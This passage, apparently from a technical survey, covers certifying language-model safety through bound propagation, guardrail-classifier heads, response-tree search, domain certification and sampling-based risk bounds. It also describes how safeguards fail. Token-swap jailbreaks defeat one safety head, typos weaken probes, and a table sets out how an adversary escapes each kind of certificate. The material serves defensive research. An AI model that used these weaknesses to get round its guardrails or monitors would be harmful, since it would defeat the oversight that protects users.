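Researchers in this camp infer that the remaining looseness has identifiable causes and that they can reduce it step by step. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured several of these causes on very small examples. In one example with a single attention row, the total gap after the softmax step was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from bounding the values separately from the scores and 0.048 from ignoring the dependence between scores. When a ReLU layer followed, its relaxation alone contributed 0.625. As next steps, they propose optimizing over scores and values together and replacing the score box with a smaller region that reflects the dependence between scores.

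The obvious objection is that these models are all tiny. The largest in the experiments above have six layers, and Vertex-Softmax has been tested on only one attention block at a time. The models classify short reviews or small images, and none generates text. A method that certifies 1.2% of ten-digit images at a modest radius seems far from able to certify a chatbot.

Supporters reply that tighter primitives, the bounds on single operations, carry over to larger models. The mathematics of a product or a softmax is the same in a model with billions of weights as in a one-layer classifier, so the proofs of soundness apply unchanged. The gains also seem to grow with depth, since a tighter bound in one layer narrows the input ranges for the next. Huang and colleagues expect their method to have a greater advantage on larger architectures for this reason. Liu and colleagues add that their search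 took 34 to 97 times as long as the older verifier, with no upward trend as layers were added.

The reply is convincing about soundness but less so about tightness. A verifier's certified radius can shrink even as its advantage over an older verifier grows, if the older verifier's radius shrinks faster. In Shi and colleagues' Yelp experiments, the average ℓ₁ radius fell from 1.81 with one layer to 0.28 with three, a factor of about 2.5 per added layer. At that rate, even the best gain that Liu and colleagues reported, a factor of 3.6, would make up for less than two additional layers.

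## The case for certifying only a safety classifier

Convex relaxation bounds loosen with every transformer layer, but this matters less if the verifier has only one layer to cover. Companies often run a language model alongside a guardrail classifier, a separate model that blocks prompts or responses it scores as harmful. Some researchers propose certifying part of this classifier instead of the language model. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues make the most direct case for this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026). They object that developers rely only on red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful content through, to show that their guardrails work, and that red-teaming provides no evidence about attacks nobody tried.

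A guardrail classifier is often a fine-tuned language model, so verifying all of it would run into the same problems with depth. Its last step, the classification head, is much simpler. The transformer turns a text into a vector x of d numbers, called its representation, and the head computes a score σ(w·x + b), where the weights w and the bias b are fixed. The classifier flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Kezins and colleagues verify only this head. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production-grade guardrail that includes linear probes, which are heads of the same kind applied to a language model's activations as it generates text. Results about linear heads would therefore apply to components that developers already use.

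### Checking a box of harmful representations

Kezins and colleagues run known harmful texts through the classifier, record the representation of each, enclose these points in a convex region, and check whether the head flags every point in the region. The examples replace a definition of harm, so nobody has to specify a set of harmful texts token by token.

The simplest region is a box, in which each coordinate xᵢ ranges between limits lᵢ and uᵢ independently of the others. Since σ is increasing, the lowest score occurs where w·x + b is lowest. Interval bound propagation moves each coordinate to the worse of its two limits, so the minimum is

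z_min = b + min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d·l_d, w_d·u_d),

and the head flags the whole box exactly when σ(z_min) > τ. The bound has no gap, because each term has its own coordinate and all of them can reach their worst values at once.

Suppose w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 2. The worst corner is (1, 2), where z = 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the score is about 0.62. The box passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.8.

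The failure at 0.8 could be an artifact of the box. If all the harmful representations lie on the line from (1, 0) to (3, 2), then z runs from 2.5 to 4.5 along it, so each scores at least 0.92 and none lies in the corner that fails. Kezins and colleagues reduce such empty space by rotating the box to fit the main directions of the data. In the example, a box aligned with the line shrinks to the line itself and passes. Rotating the weights along with the data leaves every score unchanged, so this step adds no error. Kezins and colleagues also tried sorting the representations into clusters and drawing a separate box around each.

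### No classifier passed

Kezins and colleagues fine-tuned three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They built the regions from 10,000 harmful exchanges in ToxiGen. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) created ToxiGen by prompting GPT-3 for toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. Nearly all the statements are free of slurs and profanity.

Each classifier has two thresholds, both derived from a separate test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign exchanges. The optimal threshold gives the best balance between catching harmful exchanges and passing benign ones. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score of any harmful exchange in the test set, so it catches all 100.

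None of the three classifiers passed at either threshold. The single box always contained a point that the classifier would miss, and where there were several boxes, at least one did. Kezins and colleagues cannot say what text would produce such a point, because a single vector compresses the whole exchange and they have no way to invert it. Some of the 10,000 known harmful exchanges already score far below both thresholds, with minimum scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, and the researchers cite this against the objection that no such text exists.

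This shows that the classifiers have real flaws, but it also makes verifying the single box redundant. The box contains every exchange used to build it, so one low score among them makes it fail, and ordinary testing would find that score. Verification could have added information only if all 10,000 exchanges had passed. This doesn't necessarily apply to the clustered boxes, because clustering can leave outlying exchanges out of every box. Some of their failures may come from corners of the boxes that contain no exchanges.

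A worst-case test is also very sensitive to wrong labels. ToxiGen labels each statement by the prompt that produced it, and Hartvigsen and colleagues found that human annotators judged 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked to be hate speech. If the same rate held here, about 550 of the 10,000 exchanges would have disputable labels, and any one of them could make the box fail the test. But at least some of the misses are genuine, such as one Kezins and colleagues print that lists plainly sexist remarks.

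### Coverage under a Gaussian mixture

Their other method replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of K bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful representations. Component c has weight π_c, mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, so within that component z has mean w·μ_c + b and variance wᵀΣ_c w. Let t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) be the value of z at which the score equals the threshold, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability that the head flags a random draw from the mixture is the sum over components of

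π_c · Φ((w·μ_c + b − t) / √(wᵀΣ_c w)).

With τ = 0.8, the same head has t of about 1.39. If the distribution is a single Gaussian component centered at (2, 1), with variance 0.5 in each coordinate and covariance 0.4, then z has mean 3.5 and variance 0.9, and the coverage is 98.7%. Coverage can never reach 100%, because a Gaussian assigns some probability to every region. The missing 1.3% does not correspond to any known prompts. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but its accuracy for real prompts depends on how well that distribution fits them.

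The fit can greatly affect the coverage. Estimating a full covariance matrix takes many more examples than there are dimensions, so for Llama, Kezins and colleagues used only the variances and set the covariances to zero. Doing the same in the example raises the variance of z to 2.5 and lowers the coverage to 90.9%, even though the head and the variances of the coordinates don't change.

| Classifier | Harmful test exchanges flagged, optimal threshold | Mixture coverage, optimal threshold | Mixture coverage, pessimistic threshold |
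|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Kezins and colleagues read BERT's 55% as a sign that its safety margin is thin. A poor fit seems at least as likely an explanation, since BERT flagged 86 of the 100 harmful test exchanges at the same threshold. The head uses only one number, z, so a developer can see how z is distributed by scoring a large sample of harmful texts, without fitting anything in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

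Ranking arguments give guarantees without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If a threshold equals the lowest of 100 harmful scores, the chance that a new harmful exchange from the same source scores lower is at most 1 in 101. About 100 of 10,000 exchanges should then fall below the pessimistic threshold, so it is unsurprising that some did. *ConformalGuard* (2026) and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) use related arguments to limit how often a classifier flags harmless inputs. These arguments assume that new inputs resemble the old ones, but attackers have good reason to choose inputs that don't.

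### Harmful prompts that land outside

Even if a classifier had passed, the result would cover only prompts whose representations fall inside the boxes. To measure that coverage, Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 harmful exchanges and tested them on the other 100. A single box captured 83% of those 100 for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama, and clustering raised Llama's figure to 28% at best. They conclude that the larger model spreads harmful content over a wider and more scattered region.

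The number of dimensions could explain most of the difference. If we rank N examples and a new one from the same source along one coordinate, the new one is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places, so it falls outside the old range with probability 2/(N + 1). Across d coordinates, the chance of falling outside at least one range is at most 2d/(N + 1). Llama's representations have 4,096 dimensions, so with 9,900 examples this limit is 83%, and the box should capture at least 17% of new exchanges. The standard small versions of BERT and GPT-2 have 768 dimensions, so their boxes should capture at least 84%. Both figures are close to the measured ones. The argument is only approximate here because the rotation of the box also depends on the data, but it suggests that more examples would help. Guaranteeing a miss rate below 1% for Llama would take about 820,000 examples.

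More examples from the same source would not help with other kinds of harm. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that harms missing from the examples, such as privacy violations or help with self-harm, receive no certificate. Small input errors can also change a representation. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a combination of common typing errors cut the detection rate of probes that read a single position by 12 percentage points, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

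Work on self-driving cars suggests one remedy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, verified the last layers of an Audi network that computes where a car should go next. They also built their region from training data, so their proof holds only while the network's activations stay inside it, and they proposed a monitor that warns whenever the activations leave. The check is fast. According to *Outside the Box* (2019), testing whether a vector lies in a box takes time proportional to the vector's dimension d.

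Such a monitor would be less useful for a guardrail. In the Llama test, most harmful and most benign exchanges fell outside the box, so a developer could not use a warning to tell them apart. The developer could instead draw the box around harmless prompts and block everything outside it, but by the same counting argument, this could also block a large share of new harmless prompts.

Empty corners also have a possible remedy. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) searched for those far from any training data, then retrained the layers above to give low-confidence predictions there. A guardrail developer could similarly train the head to flag the empty corners of a harmful region. This risks overblocking, because a head that flags everything passes every test of this kind. At GPT-2's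 pessimistic threshold, only 55% of flagged exchanges were harmful, compared with 77% at the optimal threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. To be useful, a certificate would therefore need to include a limit on false alarms.

### Starting a few layers lower

If the classifier has a linear head, certifying a convex region adds little to testing the known prompts. The smallest convex region around the known representations is their convex hull, which consists of all their weighted averages. A linear function reaches its minimum over the hull at one of the original points, so certifying the hull is the same as testing the known prompts. Certifying a box around the hull adds only the space between the hull and the box's walls.

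With a nonlinear layer, a classifier can flag two prompts and still miss a point between them. Suppose it flags x when ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) exceeds 1, and the known harmful prompts lie at −2 and 2. It flags both but misses the midpoint, 0. Testing the known prompts would not reveal this gap, but a verifier would. If the region started one or two layers below the head, a proof could therefore provide information that testing those prompts does not, and the relaxation would have few layers in which to loosen.

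In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) correct a classifier's mistakes by adjusting the layer just before the final one, then certify a ball around each corrected example's representation. If the right label leads by a margin g, and the two layers together can stretch any distance by a factor of at most L, the certified radius is g/(2L). The repair step uses a linear approximation of the network, so they check the corrected predictions on the real network afterward.

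The same approach would suit some newer safety classifiers. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) fits a convex polytope of safe representations and treats anything outside it as unsafe. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) put a single ReLU layer in front of the polytope. On Qwen3.5-9B, two planes were then enough to classify 12 of 14 harm categories with roughly 95% to 99% accuracy. They offer no certificate and leave adversarial prompts to future work, but a verifier could relax the ReLU layer with triangles and use a linear program to check whether a box of harmful representations touches the safe polytope.

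Extending the certificate below an attention layer would take far more computation. The final representation depends on every position in the layer beneath, so the region would have to cover all the tokens together. For a 100-token prompt to Llama, that means about 410,000 coordinates instead of 4,096. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) carried bounds through attention in GPT-2 to show which token a given head attends to most. Its largest perturbations were about 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest substitute token. Beyond the first layer, it also relied on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, enlarged by a safety factor, so those bounds are not strictly proven.

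### Guardrails certified against changes to the input

A certificate can also cover changes to one prompt instead of a region built from many. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) studies a safety head that reads token embeddings in order and updates a state by xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ, where uₜ is the current embedding. Let a be the largest row sum of absolute values in A, and β the same for B. If every embedding coordinate can move by up to δ, each step multiplies the largest half-width of the intervals bounding the state's coordinates by at most a and adds at most δβ. When a is below 1, this half-width never exceeds δβ/(1 − a), however long the text, but otherwise the bound keeps growing with each token.

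Thapliyal added a training penalty that pushes *a* below 1. On a small classifier of toxic comments, *a* fell from 1.091 to 0.999, which reduces the bound on the half-width over 64 tokens from about 2,900δβ to 62δβ. The share of correctly classified comments that had a certificate rose from 41% to 59% at δ = 0.0001 and from 0.3% to 26% at δ = 0.001. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the shift that a typical typo causes.

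Thapliyal calls these intervals exact. They are exact for a single step but not, in general, over many steps, because two coordinates of the state can depend on the same token. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) proves that intervals stay exact over time for a narrower class, in which the coordinates evolve separately with nonnegative coefficients. For Thapliyal's head, writing the score as one linear function of all the embeddings, as CROWN would, gives the score's exact range and could certify more comments.

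The proof covers only this small classifier, not the larger head that Thapliyal used for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The larger head caught about 99% of the harmful requests in two standard collections, but attacks that swapped individual tokens defeated it on 93% of direct requests without access to its gradients and on 100% with access. Logistic regression on the average of the embeddings detected harmful prompts at least as well. Such a probe is also easy to certify, although Thapliyal argues that it cannot offer a certificate. If each embedding coordinate moves by at most δ, so does each coordinate of the average, and the probe's score before the sigmoid changes by at most δ‖w‖₁.

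*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) avoids embeddings with a procedure called erase-and-check. In its simplest form, it removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has appended no more tokens than the limit, one of the versions is the original harmful request. The filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on the procedure's detection rate under attack. The procedure needs no relaxation and works with any filter, but its guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request.

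## The case for bounding a model's outputs instead of its internals

Several research groups run the full-size language model unchanged and derive guarantees from the token probabilities or text it produces, much as erase-and-check does with its filter. Because they never replace the network with a convex approximation, a deeper network does not make the bounds looser.

In *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) disputes the common view that formal methods are too rigid for frontier models or can't scale to them. Singh helped develop one of the early linear relaxations and has since coauthored three of the output-level methods described below.

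### Searching the tree of responses

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a constraint. They argue that existing neural network verifiers, which analyze a fixed map from input to output, cannot handle text sampled one token at a time.

The possible responses form a tree. Its root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and a special end token completes a response. The probability of reaching a node is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. One run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities of all the branches leaving a node. The full tree is far too large to build, so the verifier, BEAVER, builds only the most probable part and tracks how much probability remains unexplored.

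The leaves of the partly built tree make up the frontier. Some are responses that satisfy the constraint, some violate it, and the rest are unresolved. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the root as the only leaf, unresolved, with bounds of 0 and 1.
2. Select the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
3. If it is a complete response, check it against the constraint. Otherwise, run the model once and replace the leaf with its children.
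4. Set the lower bound to the total probability of the satisfying leaves, and the upper bound to 1 minus the total probability of the violating leaves.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every unresolved leaf has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or the budget of forward passes runs out.

The conference abstract, *Beaver*, covers only prefix-closed constraints, meaning those whose violations later tokens cannot repair. For example, if a constraint forbids a certain word, a verifier can reject a partial response as soon as the word appears, because every continuation will also violate the constraint. The latest version, from November 2026, allows any deterministic check of complete responses and uses early rejection as a shortcut where the constraint permits it.

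Suppose the constraint forbids token B. At the root, the model gives the end token a probability of 0.3, A 0.6 and B 0.1. Ending immediately satisfies the constraint, B violates it, and A is unresolved, so the bounds are 0.3 and 0.9. The next forward pass expands A. Following A, the model gives the end token a probability of 0.5, A 0.3 and B 0.2. Multiplying each by 0.6 gives the probabilities of the three new leaves.

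| Leaf | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| End | 0.30 | Satisfies |
| B | 0.10 | Violates |
| A, end | 0.30 | Satisfies |
| A, A | 0.18 | Unresolved |
| A, B | 0.12 | Violates |

The bounds are now 0.60 and 0.78. The gap of 0.18 is the probability of the one unresolved leaf. If the model kept giving the same probabilities after each further A, every expansion would shrink the gap to 30% of its previous size, and both bounds would approach about 0.729.

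Both bounds hold at every step because the leaves' probabilities always sum to 1. Expanding a leaf only divides its probability among its children. Satisfying leaves count fully toward the true probability, violating leaves contribute nothing, and an unresolved leaf may contribute anything from zero to its full probability. Resolving a leaf either raises the lower bound or lowers the upper one. To save memory, BEAVER discards very improbable branches but counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds remain valid.

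Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among methods that expand one node per forward pass, none can resolve everything above a given tolerance in fewer passes than always expanding the most probable leaf.

### What the search can certify

Wadhwa and colleagues tested how often five models with 4 to 70 billion weights leaked email addresses, wrote insecure code or produced toxic text. Each of these three tasks had 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. They classified a prompt as risky if the bounds proved that more than 10% of responses violated the constraint, safe if they proved that at most 10% did, and open otherwise.

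They compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. The table gives the toxicity results for the four larger models. The bounds are on the probability of a nontoxic response, averaged over the 300 prompts.

| Model | Bounds from BEAVER | Bounds from sampling | Risky prompts found by BEAVER | Risky prompts found by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
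| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031–0.317 | 0.020–0.954 | 281 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004–0.394 | 0.002–0.977 | 262 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566–0.786 | 0.552–0.996 | 93 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022–0.237 | 0.011–0.972 | 279 | 34 |

Across all five models, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky for toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many for insecure code. Checking a prompt took about two minutes on one or two high-end processors. No relaxation has produced useful bounds for models anywhere near this size.

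The factor of 7.6 is weaker evidence of BEAVER's ability to find risky prompts than it may seem, because the sampling verifier also had to give bounds with no chance of error, a demanding standard for sampling. An ordinary statistical test could flag many of the same prompts with very few responses. For instance, if five of ten sampled responses are toxic, the true rate is above 18% with 95% confidence. BEAVER's main advantage is that its verdict doesn't depend on which responses happen to be sampled.

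The method is also better at proving risk than safety. When early rejection applies, the first few tokens can establish a violation. To certify a prompt as safe, BEAVER has to find complete, acceptable responses that together account for at least 90% of the probability, and this threshold still allows one violation in ten. To certify a rate below one in a million, it would have to leave less than a millionth of the probability unresolved.

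Longer responses make this much harder. If every token in the most likely response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 3% at 32 tokens but about 10⁻²³ at 500 tokens. No practical number of such long responses adds up to a noticeable share of the total probability. Wadhwa and colleagues limited responses to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, and they name longer responses as the next step.

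For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the reasoning was sampled and BEAVER was run only on the answer. In the insecure-code task, even when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the check, BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

Each of these bounds covers one prompt, so in the terms used for relaxation, the input set contains exactly one input. Changing a single word of the prompt changes the probabilities throughout the tree, so BEAVER has to start again.

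### Comparing every response with a guide model

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) obtain a bound that holds for every prompt. They aim to keep a specialized chatbot on topic, so that a medical assistant, for example, cannot help with tax fraud. They pair the main model L with a much smaller guide model G, which they train only on text about the permitted topic. The guide assigns a probability G(y) to a response y without receiving the user's prompt.

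Their procedure, VALID, samples a response of N tokens from L and accepts it if

log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where k is a threshold that the developer chooses. If the response fails, VALID samples another, up to T times, and then declines to answer. The combined system M satisfies

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y) for every prompt x.

On any one attempt, the system outputs y with probability L(y|x) if y passes the test and with probability zero if it fails. If y passes, L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). Over at most T attempts, the probability of outputting y is therefore at most T·2^(kN)·G(y). This bound does not depend on x, so no jailbreak can raise it.

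Suppose that k = 5, T = 1, and the guide gives a probability of 0.001 to each token of a 20-token off-topic response. Then G(y) is 10⁻⁶⁰, 2^(kN) is 2¹⁰⁰, and the bound is about 10⁻³⁰. For an on-topic response with guide probabilities of 0.05 per token, the bound is above 1, so it places no limit on the response. An attacker may find a prompt that makes L very likely to produce the off-topic response, but VALID then rejects the response because the ratio of L's probability to G's exceeds the threshold, so the response can pass only under prompts that make it improbable.

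Emde and colleagues tested this on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. When k was set so that VALID rejected 10% of on-topic responses, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic test responses in all three settings. The medical system used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a guide with 184 million.

Tighter bounds cause more refusals. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic response in the medical test data required rejecting 15% of on-topic answers. With rejected answers counted as wrong, the score on PubMedQA, a medical question benchmark, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and to 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2026) proposes another sampling method, which provides a controllable risk threshold without any refusals.

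The inequality limits the probability of each off-topic response separately, but not the total probability of an off-topic response, which is the sum over all of them. There are far more than 10¹⁰ off-topic responses, so a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ on each barely constrains the total. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the sum, and they certify a finite list of test responses instead. They suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one response from such a list per year. That limit works if the list contains a single response, but for a list of 1,000, the limit on each would have to be about 1,000 times lower.

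A fixed threshold K, in place of kN, would solve the summing problem. Adding the inequality over all off-topic responses would then give

P(off-topic | x) ≤ 2^K · T · P(guide produces off-topic text).

A developer could estimate the last factor by sampling from the guide, and the result would hold for every prompt. But the ratio between the two models tends to grow with each token. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the ratio doubles with every on-topic token, so K must be at least 20 to accept a 20-token answer. That multiplies the guide's off-topic rate by about a million, so keeping the total below 1% would require a guide that goes off topic less than once in 100 million responses.

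The method also depends on what the guide can recognize. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" to a question about how often to shower. A guide that doesn't receive the question cannot detect that the answer is off topic. Small guides may also fail to distinguish a correct statement from its opposite. The inequality still holds in such cases, but it allows the bad response a high probability. A developer could also compare the system with a reference model, an approach related to the bound implied by KL-regularized tuning.

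### Estimating risk from samples

The most widely applicable methods need only a model's responses, so testers can use them through a commercial interface. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) starts with the simplest case, in which a tester samples n responses to one prompt and a checker finds x of them harmful. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934, converts these counts into limits on the true rate of harm. At 95% confidence, the lower limit is the true rate that would produce x or more harmful responses in 2.5% of such samples, and the upper limit is the rate that would produce x or fewer in 2.5% of them.

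Suppose that none of 50 responses is harmful. The lower limit is then zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of 50 harmless responses is (1 − p)⁵⁰, and setting this equal to 0.025 gives

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.071.

The interval therefore runs from 0% to 7.1%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 368 harmless responses in a row, and one in a million takes about 3.7 million. The number of responses needed does not depend on the model's size, although larger models need more compute to generate them. Such limits are called probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds because there is a small chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the interval misses the true rate.

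Sampling also provides little information about rare harms. Nazeri and colleagues asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive, with a total limit of 1,000 generated tokens. They observed no harmful response, so the interval for the rate of harmful responses ran from zero to about 5%. They then searched the response tree for harmful branches under the same limit, using a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates harmful from harmless responses. The harmful responses they found had a total probability of about 4 in 10 million in one setting. The true rate cannot be lower than this total, even if the search used a poor direction and missed most of the harmful responses.

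This lower bound proves that the model can produce the response, but it can't show that the response is rare. The check in this experiment was also crude, since it flagged any response that named one of three chemicals.

### Certificates over distributions of prompts

The same interval can cover many prompts if the tester draws them at random from a specified distribution. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a framework called LLMCert-B. Each sample is a set of prompts that differ only in the gender or race they mention, preceded by a random prefix. A bias detector checks whether the model's responses treat the groups differently.

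Chaudhary and colleagues rejected existing neural network certifiers because the certifiers need access to the model's weights and lose so much precision on larger models that their results are inconclusive. Both objections matter to outside auditors, but only the one about precision applies to a company that checks its own model, since it has the weights.

Each certificate used 50 samples, so the best possible result was a probability of unbiased responses between 93% and 100%, the mirror image of the interval calculated above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to this result with every kind of prefix tested on it. Without a prefix, 99.8% of GPT-4's responses in the gender test were unbiased. With prefixes that mixed instructions from known jailbreaks, the average interval was 80% to 96% for GPT-4 and 22% to 42% for Mistral-7B.

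Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, extended the approach to whole conversations. They argue that a ball around an input, the usual input set for a relaxation, does not naturally describe an attack made up of ordinary-looking questions. They built 68 scenarios about cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons, each with 100 questions related to a harmful goal, and linked questions with similar meanings. One distribution of conversations comes from following random paths through these links. In another, the next question tends to move closer to the harmful goal if the model answers and further from it if the model refuses.

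For each scenario and distribution, GPT-4o judged whether any response in 50 sampled conversations revealed the harmful information. For cybercrime with random questions and inserted jailbreaks, the median interval was 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's interval rose to 20% to 47% when the questions were adapted to refusals. Both of Claude's intervals are valid because they measure different distributions of conversations, but neither gives the success rate of an attacker who uses some other strategy.

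All these intervals also depend on the checker's verdicts being correct. The gender-bias detector in LLMCert-B agreed with human judgment 76% of the time, so its errors could easily exceed the 7% that the best interval leaves open. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows how to bound a judge's error rate under a fixed distribution of prompts and responses. If the judge flags at most 2% of responses and misses harm in at most another 3%, the true rate of harm is at most 5%. The bound on the judge's errors has to come from the same distribution as the responses being judged.

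BEAVER can also replace response sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts per task at random, used BEAVER to classify each one, and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email-address distribution are risky for each of the five models. BEAVER proves each classification, so the only randomness comes from the choice of prompts.

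### Worst-case and distributional guarantees

Researchers use the word "certificate" for two kinds of guarantee. A worst-case guarantee, the kind a convex relaxation proves, holds for every input in a set, including the one an attacker would choose. A distributional guarantee limits how often failures occur when inputs come from a specified random process. Chaudhary and colleagues state that their guarantees describe average behavior, because the prefixes they sample are not the worst possible ones.

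| Method | What it covers | What it assumes | How an adversary can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search for one prompt | All responses to that prompt, up to a length limit | Access to token probabilities, a fixed sampling method and a correct checker | Change the prompt |
| Domain certification | Every prompt, for each response on a list | A guide that gives off-topic text a low probability, and a filter that stays in place | Seek a harmful response that is missing from the list or that the guide scores highly |
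| Sampling over prompts | The average over a distribution of prompts or conversations | Independent samples and a correct judge | Choose a rare prompt, or one from outside the distribution |

An attacker can succeed despite a distributional guarantee, even using only conversations drawn from that distribution. If 1% of conversations succeed, an attacker who tries 100 random ones has a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also share a successful conversation, and the people who reuse it are sampling from a very different distribution. Distributional guarantees are more informative about accidental harm, if the sampled prompts resemble real users' prompts.

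Domain certification is the only one of these methods that covers every prompt, but its guarantee applies to the whole system, including the guide, rather than to the language model alone. If a company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the guide. Wadhwa and colleagues raise this objection to external filters in general and present BEAVER as a check on the weights themselves.

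Relaxation could in principle extend the tree search from one prompt to many. If a relaxation gave a lower limit on each token's probability that held for every prompt in a set, multiplying these limits along a path would give a lower limit on the probability of that response. BEAVER's two bounds can be computed from these response limits alone. But errors in the token limits would multiply too. If each were half the true probability, the bound for a 32-token response would be about 4 billion times too small.

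## The case against worst-case proofs about large networks

Researchers who work on tighter relaxations assume that a worst-case proof about a large network is worth pursuing. Some of those who doubt this are enthusiastic about formal proof. Some doubters would accept a well-supported estimate of how the network behaves, while others would still use proofs but apply them to the AI's actions or to the software around it. Critics of both relaxations and these alternatives object that proofs only move the uncertainty somewhere else.

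### Proof as too strict a standard

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024), Jacob Hilton argued that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof must account for every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those irrelevant to the behavior in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof must assume that the term takes its worst value.

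For example, some image networks have a neuron that detects curves using the output of another curve detector in an earlier layer. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, a verifier would have to show that no other neuron cancels the earlier one's signal. Researchers who study these circuits normally assume that no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

Suppose the part of a network responsible for the right answer contributes 5 to the logit margin, and 400 incidental interactions each contribute between −0.1 and 0.1. A proof that bounds the interactions one at a time has to allow for a total of −40, which gives a vacuous lower bound of −35 on the margin. But if the interactions vary independently around zero, their total has a standard deviation of at most 2, and the margin is positive on roughly 99% of inputs. The worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of interactions,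 whereas the typical total grows only with its square root.

ARC's main evidence comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, whose work ARC supported. They trained a small transformer to output the largest of k numbers, then wrote several formal proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain value. The longest proof runs the network on every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. For four numbers between 0 and 63, that would take 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. The shortest proof establishes only that accuracy is at least 0%, which requires no computation. The proofs in between use what the researchers had learned about how the network finds the maximum. When they understood the network better, they could prove a tighter bound with a proof of the same length, but even among the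 best proofs, shorter ones gave looser bounds.

Nobody can run a language model on every prompt, so any feasible proof about one would have to be far shorter than a brute-force check. ARC infers that the bound from such a proof would be too loose to use. It adds that mathematicians generally find it hard to prove a lack of structure. One of its examples is the claim that the digits of π behave like random digits. Nearly everyone believed this claim, but in 2024 ARC regarded a proof as out of reach.

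The trade-off exists, but it doesn't determine how loose a certificate for a larger network must be. The frontier consists of the best proofs that a few researchers found for one small model, and better ones may exist. Those proofs also cover all inputs, whereas a certificate for a small set of inputs around one prompt only has to bound how the interactions vary within that set. A sound proof can also sometimes show that error terms cancel. The semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues did this for a hidden layer with random weights, though it required a lot of computation.

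### What a heuristic explanation offers instead

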